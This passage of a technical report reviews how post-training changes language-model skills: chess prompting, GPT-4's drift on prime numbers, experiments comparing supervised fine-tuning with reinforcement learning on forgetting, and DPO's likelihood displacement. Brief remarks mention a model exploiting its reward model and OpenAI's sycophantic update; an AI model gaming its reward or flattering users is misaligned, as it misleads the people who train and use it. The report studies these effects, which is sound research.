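Dynomight's next experiments suggested that the chat format was hiding the skill. According to Willison, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when the prompt included three examples of a position and a valid reply, and the model had to repeat all the moves so far before adding its own.

Both changes make the task look more like pretraining. A chess record on a web page is an unbroken list, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5", and a base model gets a lot of practice predicting the next item. In a chat, the list is in the user's message and the model gives the next move in a separate reply, where web pages don't put chess moves. If the model first writes out "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.", its move again follows directly from an ordinary game record. The repetition may also help it keep track of where the pieces are, since it predicts each token from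 all the text before it. The examples show that the reply should be a move in standard notation, with no conversation around it.

An earlier post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, describes a similar contrast in GPT-3.5's chat version. With a specialized prompt, the model followed the rules carefully, but in a conversational style it could no longer find a legal move by move 14. The evidence is a handful of games, so it is only suggestive on its own.

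Even gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model that played chess well, depended on its prompt. Carlini gave it each chess puzzle in two versions, one with the moves actually played and the other with a legal but absurd sequence that led to the same position. The model solved only half as many puzzles with the absurd sequence. It may have lost track of the board, or it may have predicted weak moves because the earlier moves looked like those of weak players. When Carlini played a joke opening that brings out White's king on the second move, the model brought out its own king in reply, as human players often do.

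GPT-4o's recovery is strong evidence that post-training didn't erase its chess ability, since prompts don't change the weights and three examples are far too few to teach the game. The chess case is therefore mostly a failure to elicit an ability the model still has, although someone who simply asks a chatbot for a game still gets a weak opponent. It's harder to tell whether tuning also did lasting damage. GPT-4o and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are different models, and OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, so nobody outside the company can measure how well it played before tuning.

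### How newer models play

By April 2026, chat models had roughly caught up with the old completion model at chess, at least by one measure. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3 Pro first in the "continuation" chess ranking with 1810 Elo and Gemini 3.1 Pro first in the "reasoning" ranking with 1869. If these ratings were on the same scale as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 1800 from 2023, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score only about 60% against it. The scales may differ, because an Elo rating depends on the pool of opponents. Still, progress at chess looks slow compared with what the same models achieved in mathematics and programming.

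*ChessArena* (2026) reports much weaker play. In more than 800 games, none of its 13 language models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1800 should score about 98% against one rated 1100, so the two sets of results can't both hold for the same models under the same conditions. *ChessArena* covers fewer models and uses four modes of play, and either could explain the difference. Given how much three examples helped GPT-4o, a gap of several hundred points between two test set-ups isn't surprising.

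The Spectator's columnist also watched a contest between language models and reported that they opened sensibly and then made serious errors, but played far better than two years earlier. Models have presumably seen the usual openings many times during pretraining, while later positions are often new to them.

None of these results compares a model before and after post-training. But *ChessArena* includes a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters that came close to much larger reasoning models, so further training aimed at chess can improve a model's play.

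### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) originally tested GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers on a set that contained only primes. Scientific American reports that accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. A revised version of the study added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy on the larger set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about the same as random guessing.

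The revision confirms part of the criticism. In June, GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so its default answer had changed. But the March version's 84% accuracy seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it nearly always guessed "prime", even for composites.

The likely explanation is that the two teams used very different composites. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't use shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a factor below 30, and about 67% are even or end in 5.

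A rule that calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise, gets every prime in that range right and about 67% of the composites. Its total of roughly 84% matches the March version's score. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this rule, but a score of 84% is no evidence that it could do more to test for primes than check the last digit. One error that Chen and colleagues quote fits this reading. The model listed the right steps for 4323 and then stated that 3 doesn't divide it, although 3 × 1441 = 4323.

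Chen and colleagues judge the model's reasoning more favorably. They read eight randomly chosen replies and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the model usually skipped the divisions, because when the number is prime, "none of these divides it" is correct whether or not the model checked.

So the March version could recognize obvious composites without rejecting the primes, but the June version no longer did. Splitting the results by whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning makes the cause clearer. Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on a second task, counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

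| Task | Prompt asked for steps | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | No | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Prime or composite | Yes | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers | No | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers | Yes | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the request for steps, the two versions differ by less than 10 points on each task, and the June version does slightly better on happy numbers. Nearly all of the drop comes from prompts that asked for steps. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its working, averaging about 2,160 characters per reply on happy numbers. In June, it left out the requested steps and gave only an answer of about 10 characters.

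This makes the happy-number result the more convincing of the two. The right answers ranged from zero to four, so a fixed default couldn't have produced 83.6%, and the March version's calculations must have helped. The June version no longer reliably followed the instruction to reason, so it stopped reliably doing the arithmetic too. Chen and colleagues didn't establish whether a more insistent prompt would have made it show its working again, so the test leaves open whether the June version could still do the arithmetic.

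GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved over the same three months. Its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version tended to answer "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, which the grader ignored. The June version reasoned before answering.

### Changes outside the weights

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this kind of drift to fine-tuning, because companies fine-tune their models regularly but can't readily repeat a pretraining run that takes months. They are probably right about GPT-4, but someone who sees only its replies can't confirm it, because parts of a commercial service other than the model's weights can also change the answers.

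The company may add hidden instructions to each prompt, and a new instruction to reply briefly could make a model skip its working without any further training. The service may send requests that look easy to a cheaper model, which would hurt performance on easy questions in particular. It may store the model's weights less precisely to save memory, which may reduce accuracy. Software faults can also corrupt replies for only some users.

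Chen and colleagues reduced some of these risks by requesting dated versions of each model and setting the randomness low. But they kept the default system prompt and couldn't inspect how OpenAI ran either version. At the time, many users suspected that OpenAI had deliberately weakened GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI denied this, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia confirmed the study wasn't suggesting it. They also mention that users may have thought GPT-4 was getting worse because people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it.

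Repeating a test on different days and from different accounts can expose a temporary fault or uneven routing, but not compression or a hidden prompt that applies to everyone. To check for those, a tester must run the weights of both versions with the same prompt, software and numerical precision. Outsiders depend on the company to name the cause when a model is closed, as OpenAI did for its sycophantic update. They can do the training themselves if the model is open, which is how Yuan traced a 30-point loss on a simple sorting task to preference training.

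## Experiments comparing imitation with reinforcement learning

Comparisons of released models couldn't show whether SFT or RL does more damage to older skills, because the models also differed in their data and starting points. Since 2025, several groups have trained copies of one model on the same prompts with each method, then tested every copy on those skills. The SFT answers usually came from a stronger model, whereas RL trains a model on answers it has just written, called "on-policy" data.

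### The same task learned in two ways

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. For SFT on mathematics, they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1 and kept one with the correct final answer. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry solutions. For RL, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt (here 64) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

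Comparing a single run of each method would show little, because a developer can always reduce forgetting by training less. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data. For each method, they plotted the best score on older skills that any run achieved at each level of accuracy on the new task. They measured older skills with six benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding.

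With reinforcement learning (RL), the model learned the new task and kept nearly all of its older skills. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), its older skills declined as it improved on the new task. In mathematics, even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp loss of older skills. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some of the older skills at first, but they deteriorated quickly as the model approached high accuracy on the new task. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights started from better scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT. When a robot-control model learned to pick up a can, it kept more of its skill with drawers under RL than under SFT.

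Some of the lost points could reflect a change in answer format. To check for deeper changes, Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the models and compared which paragraphs each network represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the answer format, though a changed representation doesn't necessarily mean a lost skill.

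### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a law that a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task's prompts. It is surprising that this measure would predict forgetting, since the losses occur on other prompts. It is also convenient, because developers can compute it without any old data.

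Testing the law thoroughly would take hundreds of language-model runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version. They trained a three-layer network to recognize items of clothing and to judge whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, using 500 images for each task. For the digit task, the network had to output a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

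This task has many equally accurate solutions, some much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose the starting network, given a 4, assigns a probability of 18% to each even digit and 2% to each odd digit, so it is right 90% of the time. In one SFT version, the label was always 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones. A network that learned this perfectly would move by ln(1/0.18), about 1.71. A network that assigned 20% to each even digit would also always be right, but would move by only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11.

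Across roughly 500 runs and intermediate versions per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, regardless of the method or labels used to train the network. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates.

Their preferred measure weights the sum by the old model's probabilities, the reverse of the formula given earlier in this report. In the toy task, the earlier formula did almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. The size of the change in the model's weights did much worse, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on how they measured it. The change in the network's internal activations also did much worse, at 0.52 to 0.55.

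A correlation like this could arise if RL moved the network less and caused less forgetting for unrelated reasons. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each image, which always-correct distribution was closest to the starting network's. They then drew SFT labels from that distribution. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. In the toy task, the answers the network learned to give mattered more than whether it learned them by imitation or by reward.

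### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%, and only A and B are correct. If RL training discards every C and the model learns to match the remaining answers, it will give A 83% of the time (50/60) and B 17%. Its answers are now always correct, but it still gives A five times as often as B. Because RL can reinforce only answers that the model samples, an answer it would almost never write has almost no chance of being learned.

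No always-correct distribution is closer to the old one. Let p be the old distribution, p(correct) the total probability it gives to correct answers, and p* the old distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled. For any distribution q that uses only correct answers,

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) - \ln p(\text{correct})$$

The last term is fixed at −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The other term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*. If SFT instead trains the model to copy a teacher that always answers B, the model is just as accurate but moves by ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

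Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes that the model matches the surviving answers almost perfectly in every round, and that its possible policies form a mathematically convenient family, which is generally not true of neural networks. Ordinary gradient steps behave a little differently. In a model with a separate adjustable score for each answer, one step raises A's score five times as much as B's, so the preference for A grows. But even if A took all the probability, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.69, still much less than 2.30.

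*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the damage to individual tokens. SFT data contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability while assigning high probability to a different one. For example, a teacher might begin its solutions with "Okay" when the student assigns 99% probability to "To". The model's own samples contain few such conflicts, because when one token has most of the probability, the model rarely samples another. Leaving these tokens out of SFT nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. The amount of conflict should also depend on the teacher. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), imitating a Qwen teacher caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

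### Which part of RL protects old skills?

RL and SFT differ in who writes the answers, but RL also often includes a KL penalty, and GRPO weights each answer by how it compares with others in its group. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested these differences separately on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each training run used one task, which was instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks the model hadn't trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests.

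Chen and colleagues generated the SFT answers with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and kept only the correct ones. REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain | REINFORCE: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
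|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE mostly learned less than SFT, which could explain some of its smaller losses on other tasks. But on Countdown, the Qwen model gained slightly more from REINFORCE than from SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, while SFT lowered its scores there by 29 points. The comparison within groups therefore seems to help the model learn the new task, but it isn't necessary for keeping old skills.

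Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to the balance of gains and losses, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Having largely ruled out both the penalty and the group comparison as explanations, Chen and colleagues credit on-policy data for that balance.

In their most informative experiment, the starting model writes the SFT answers itself and a program removes the wrong ones. Models trained this way still forgot a lot. The smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. By the argument in the previous section, imitating these answers should have caused little forgetting, because they follow the closest always-correct distribution.

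This may be because the Llama model had moved far past the nearby distribution that its training data came from. Its KL shift was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. The data contained at most five answers per prompt, and the model saw each of them twice. SFT can keep raising the probability of those answers at the expense of all the others the model might have written. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but then the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes.

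When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. RL generates new answers at every step, which takes a lot of computation, but less frequent sampling can be enough to prevent most forgetting.

### Why theory once favored imitation

These results go against the common expectation that RL causes more forgetting than SFT. The reasoning is that SFT minimizes the KL divergence weighted by the target's probabilities, which penalizes a model for missing any kind of answer in the target. RL with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence weighted by the model's own probabilities, which allows the model to produce one kind of answer and drop the rest.

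Chen and colleagues reproduced this expectation in a simulation where a single bell curve represented everything the model could say. By the time the curve covered 90% of the new target, it had lost 64% of its overlap with the old knowledge under the SFT objective and 70% under the RL objective. They then gave the model two bell curves, one of which already covered the old knowledge. Under the RL objective, that curve stayed in place while the other moved to the new target. The SFT objective took weight from the curve covering the old knowledge, which lost 12% of its overlap. The RL objective also began to cause forgetting when the new target was very far away.

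*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the SFT result exactly for a model with an old and a new component. The best fit gives the old component a weight equal to λ, the share of old examples in the data, so the weight is zero if all the examples are new. However, these simulations have no prompts, which can help a language model keep its old and new tasks separate.

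### The role of wrong answers

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting, but gave a different reason. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, which reads both images and text, on seven tasks in a row. With SFT, its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, reached 95.2% but fell to 76.1% by the end of the sequence. With GRPO, it peaked at 95.6% and ended at 93.0%. On the broader MMLU-Pro benchmark, SFT lowered the model's score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%.

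Lai and colleagues compared the two methods less evenly than Shenfeld and colleagues did. They used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, and their model learned some of the new tasks much less well with GRPO, an RL algorithm, than with SFT. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, it scored 62.2% with SFT and 41.3% with GRPO. RL also didn't always protect general skills. After training with ReMax, another RL algorithm, the model lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when prompted to reason step by step.

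According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues attributed RL's advantage to learning from wrong answers. SFT only trains a model to imitate example answers, while GRPO also lowers the probability of answers that score below average. For example, if six of eight sampled answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one a weight of −1.73.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether training on wrong answers protects old skills by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO uses the model's own right and wrong answers, while a simplified form of REINFORCE uses only its right ones. SFT uses right answers from another model, and SimPO, a preference method, uses right and wrong answers from other models. If wrong answers protected old skills, SimPO should have forgotten less than the simplified REINFORCE. But SimPO behaved like SFT, and the simplified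 REINFORCE behaved like GRPO. This is strong evidence that, at least on this task, who wrote the answers matters more than whether some of them were wrong.

In a 2026 revision, Lai and colleagues emphasize selective updates. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, GRPO gives every answer zero weight and the model doesn't change. SFT still pushes the model towards the given answer, even if the question is far beyond its ability. This explanation partly overlaps with the one based on on-policy data, since a model that never samples a right answer has none of its own to imitate. But the simplified REINFORCE keeps updating when every answer is right, so skipping those prompts can't be essential. When Lai and colleagues removed the prompts on which the model never succeeded, the average loss on earlier tasks grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points. It should have shrunk if those prompts were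 a main source of damage.

They largely agree with Chen and colleagues about the KL penalty. Removing it barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks, which was 59.5% without the penalty and 60.0% with it. But training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. The score on a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in an image also fell by 12.4 points when the model reasoned step by step. The penalty may therefore still be useful, even if it isn't the main reason that RL causes less forgetting.

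### Learning rate instead of data source

Switching from SFT to RL changes both the source of the answers and the kind of feedback. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated these two changes using distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The teacher can supply these probabilities for any text, so either model can write the text while everything else stays the same.

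The main students were Llama models with 1 billion weights, which learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from 8-billion-weight teachers. Their average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at five times that rate. Who wrote the training text made little difference. In a finer comparison on Countdown, students that trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every case.

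This weakens the claim that on-policy data by itself protects old skills. It doesn't overturn the comparisons with ordinary SFT, because training on a teacher's full set of probabilities disrupts a student less than training on a single written answer. If the teacher gives "Okay" 60% and "To" 30%, a student that prefers "To" learns to favor "Okay" while still giving "To" some probability, whereas a sampled answer that starts with "Okay" trains it toward "Okay" alone. The teachers also came from the same family as their students, which probably reduced conflicts between them further.

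Learning rate could plausibly explain part of the gap that Lai and colleagues found. It is less likely to explain the gap in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods and compared the best results.

### Where the KL law falls short

Chen and colleagues tested the KL law on their two smaller models. GRPO produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task. Across all methods and tasks, however, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Pooling the tasks makes this a harsh test, because divergences on Countdown were often more than ten times those on MMLU. But the law also failed within tasks. In four of six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model that diverged less forgot more.

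*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar mismatch using a different measure of distance. Two models had drifted almost equally far, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance, while the other, which had learned from a teacher's feedback on its own text, kept 95%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that how much performance a model keeps depends on the direction it moves as well as the distance.

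Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and identified a "circuit", a set of components that together produce most of a behavior. The components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. To find which heads contributed, they replaced some heads' activity with activity from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule, and checked whether the answer changed.

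The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads, about half of the total. The SFT model's circuit shared about 52% of these heads, and the RL model's circuit shared about 68%. The RL model also kept more of its older skills, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that KL divergence may not reliably predict forgetting and that preserved circuits may better explain RL's advantage.

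The result doesn't directly contradict the KL law, because the study measured divergence on the old tasks and the law concerns divergence on the new one. The RL run also started from the SFT model, so RL seems to have restored some heads that SFT had disrupted rather than preserved them from the start. The circuit was for answering chemistry questions, so the study doesn't show that the circuits behind the older skills survived. The evidence that circuits are the cause is still weak, because the study tested only one model and its text gives no KL values.

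Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that researchers should measure divergence on the old tasks. They prove that the loss in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D̄ is the average divergence per token, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 100 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001 per token, the bound is 0.22. It is too loose to predict how much a model will forget. It does show that a model whose behavior on the old prompts has barely changed can't have lost much, and no such guarantee follows from a small divergence on new prompts.

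Luo and colleagues also found that models trained with RL can forget a good deal when the tasks are recent and unfamiliar. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five visual reasoning tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, accuracy averaged 59.3% right after training on each task and 48.5% after all five. SFT did worse, falling from 62.8% to 40.3%. On 11 other benchmarks, the starting model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the SFT model 44.9%.

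### Why InstructGPT still forgot

InstructGPT seems to contradict most of these experiments. It lost many points on reading and translation during RL, and a much stronger KL penalty didn't fully restore them. Shenfeld and colleagues cite it as evidence that a KL penalty reduces forgetting. That is a generous reading, since Ouyang and colleagues had much more success with pretraining text. Four differences between InstructGPT and the other experiments could explain its larger losses.

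One is the reward, which in the recent experiments comes from a program that checks whether an answer is right. Once the model reliably answers correctly, it has little left to gain. In the earlier example, the model had to move by only 0.51 to be right every time. With InstructGPT, the reward model would nearly always score some other answer higher. A model that learns to always give an answer it used to write once in a thousand tries moves by ln 1,000, or 6.9. A learned reward can also favor a style that lowers accuracy, as in the example of a reward for length.

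OpenAI also trained on many kinds of customer requests, whereas Chen and colleagues taught one checkable skill at a time. The much broader training changed how OpenAI's model replied to almost any prompt, including those in the reading tests.

The studies also measure losses against different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, a base model. Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues started from models that developers had already trained as assistants, so their results exclude any skills lost in that earlier training. They might have found larger total losses if they had compared their RL models with the original base models.

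Finally, OpenAI's KL penalty covered only the customers' prompts, over 96% of which were in English, so it offered little protection for French translation. Ouyang and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to stop the model from exploiting the reward model, which is a different problem from protecting old skills. The KL law also predicts forgetting from divergence on the new prompts, but it was measured on runs that mostly had no penalty. If training directly reduces that divergence, it may no longer predict forgetting elsewhere well.

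None of these experiments changed only the reward while keeping the prompts and the starting model the same, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed to InstructGPT's losses.

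## Experiments on preference and safety training

The tasks in those experiments had answers that a program could check. Preference and safety training usually rely on example answers or comparisons between answers, which also have incidental features such as a typical length, a layout or a stock phrase. If such training lowers a model's scores, the cause may be the behavior the developer meant to teach or one of these incidental features.

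### How DPO can make preferred answers less likely

Each DPO example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards. That difference is the margin, m. DPO computes it from the reweighting formula given earlier and minimizes a loss, L, that depends only on m:

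$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}\right] \qquad L = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

At the start of training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so it always pushes to widen the margin, though less strongly as the margin grows.

The loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start at a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. With β = 0.5, the margin is 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.01), or about 1.96, and the loss falls to 0.13. Meanwhile, the total probability of answers that appear nowhere in the data rises from 80% to about 95%.

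In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". The displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

This can happen because of how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for each token. It scores a token by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The two words share much of their meaning, which the subtraction removes, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

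In this invented example, the vectors have two entries. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1), and one training step adds this difference to the text's vector.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

After training, "No" is about 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, as intended. But the model now usually answers "Yes".

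Razin and colleagues saw this in real models, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In other cases the shift was harmless, for example from "Yes" to "yes".

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models that already followed instructions refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as better than compliance. The models were already fairly cautious, so for over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a small Gemma model fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. They attribute the drop to pairs in which the two answers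 were too similar, and refusal rates rose when they trained on pairs whose answers clearly differed. They also note that DPO often improves instruction following and benchmark scores, which suggests that displacement is often harmless for those tasks.

### What happens to other skills as the margin grows

While Razin and colleagues measured the behavior they were training, Yuan measured skills unrelated to most of the preference data. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, had first gone through SFT on 862 examples about company filings. Yuan then gave it preference training with eight random seeds, changing only a small add-on equal to 0.034% of the weights.

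In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the rejected answer was a shortened version of the long preferred one, without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, both answers were commands for software tools, and the rejected one named the wrong tool. Yuan also added an SFT term to the loss to keep the preferred answers likely, and their probability barely changed. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected answers less likely. The margin reached about 7, which means each token of a rejected answer had become roughly a million times less likely on average.

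Yuan tested three skills with 160 questions each. Extraction meant copying a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date from a passage. Tool calls meant writing a command for a software tool, and sorting meant replying with one of five labels and nothing else.

| Skill | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
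| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Sorting | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

The intervals belong to an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing changed, so a study with too few questions can miss a real loss and report "no significant difference". An equivalence test assumes that the score changed by at least a set amount, here 5 points, unless the data rule that out. A skill passed if both 90% intervals lay entirely between −5 and +5 and at least seven of the eight seeds stayed within 5 points. Extraction passed, but tool calls failed because one interval extended to −5.31. Both intervals for tool calls exclude zero, so some loss is very likely, though the result doesn't prove a loss of 5 points.

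In Yuan's pilot runs, extraction appeared to collapse midway through training because the grader accepted only exact matches and the model had begun to write a section number as "1" where the reference answer was "Item 1". Across all eight seeds, accuracy at that point is 0.62 under strict matching and 0.99 if harmless variants count as correct. Yuan settled on the more lenient rule before the main runs, which kept the study from reporting a large regression that didn't exist.

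Formatting errors explain only part of the loss in sorting. At the end of training, the model gave a valid but wrong label on 26% of questions and no valid label on 11%, often because it made one up, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Counting every invalid reply as correct would raise accuracy to only 74%, almost 20 points below its starting level. The loss ranged from 17 to 45 points depending on the seed.

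Yuan suspects that the preference for long, detailed answers caused the regression, since a bare label is very unlike such answers. But extraction also needs a short, fixed format, and performance on it held up, possibly because at least half of its questions concerned the same companies and filing sections as the preference data. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations. Yuan also had no run without the added SFT term, which itself trains the model to write long prose, so it isn't clear whether the preference comparisons or the SFT term caused the regression.

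The study is careful, but it has a single author and covers one small model, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the preference data. Yuan set the tests and pass marks before the main runs, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, but only Yuan's own files show when this was done. Two of the eight seeds repeated the pilot runs, but the results are nearly the same without them.

### Imitating a weaker model or comparing two

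A model can learn from comparing answers that would be bad examples to copy. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 8,000 questions that need several web searches to two small Qwen 3 models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights. They marked the larger model's answers as preferred without checking them. They then trained two stronger models, each with 8 billion weights, either by SFT on the preferred answers alone or by preference training on the pairs. The table gives the average word-overlap score on seven sets of search questions.

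| Model | Before | SFT on preferred answers | Preference training on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Tülu3-8B | 48.7 | 43.8 | 51.3 |

SFT taught the stronger models to copy a weaker one, including its mistakes. Preference training instead uses comparisons, which show how the better of two weak models differs from the worse one. After this training, Qwen3-8B verified what it had found on 76% of a sample of questions, up from 57%, but the share on which it adapted its searches fell from 24% to 15%.

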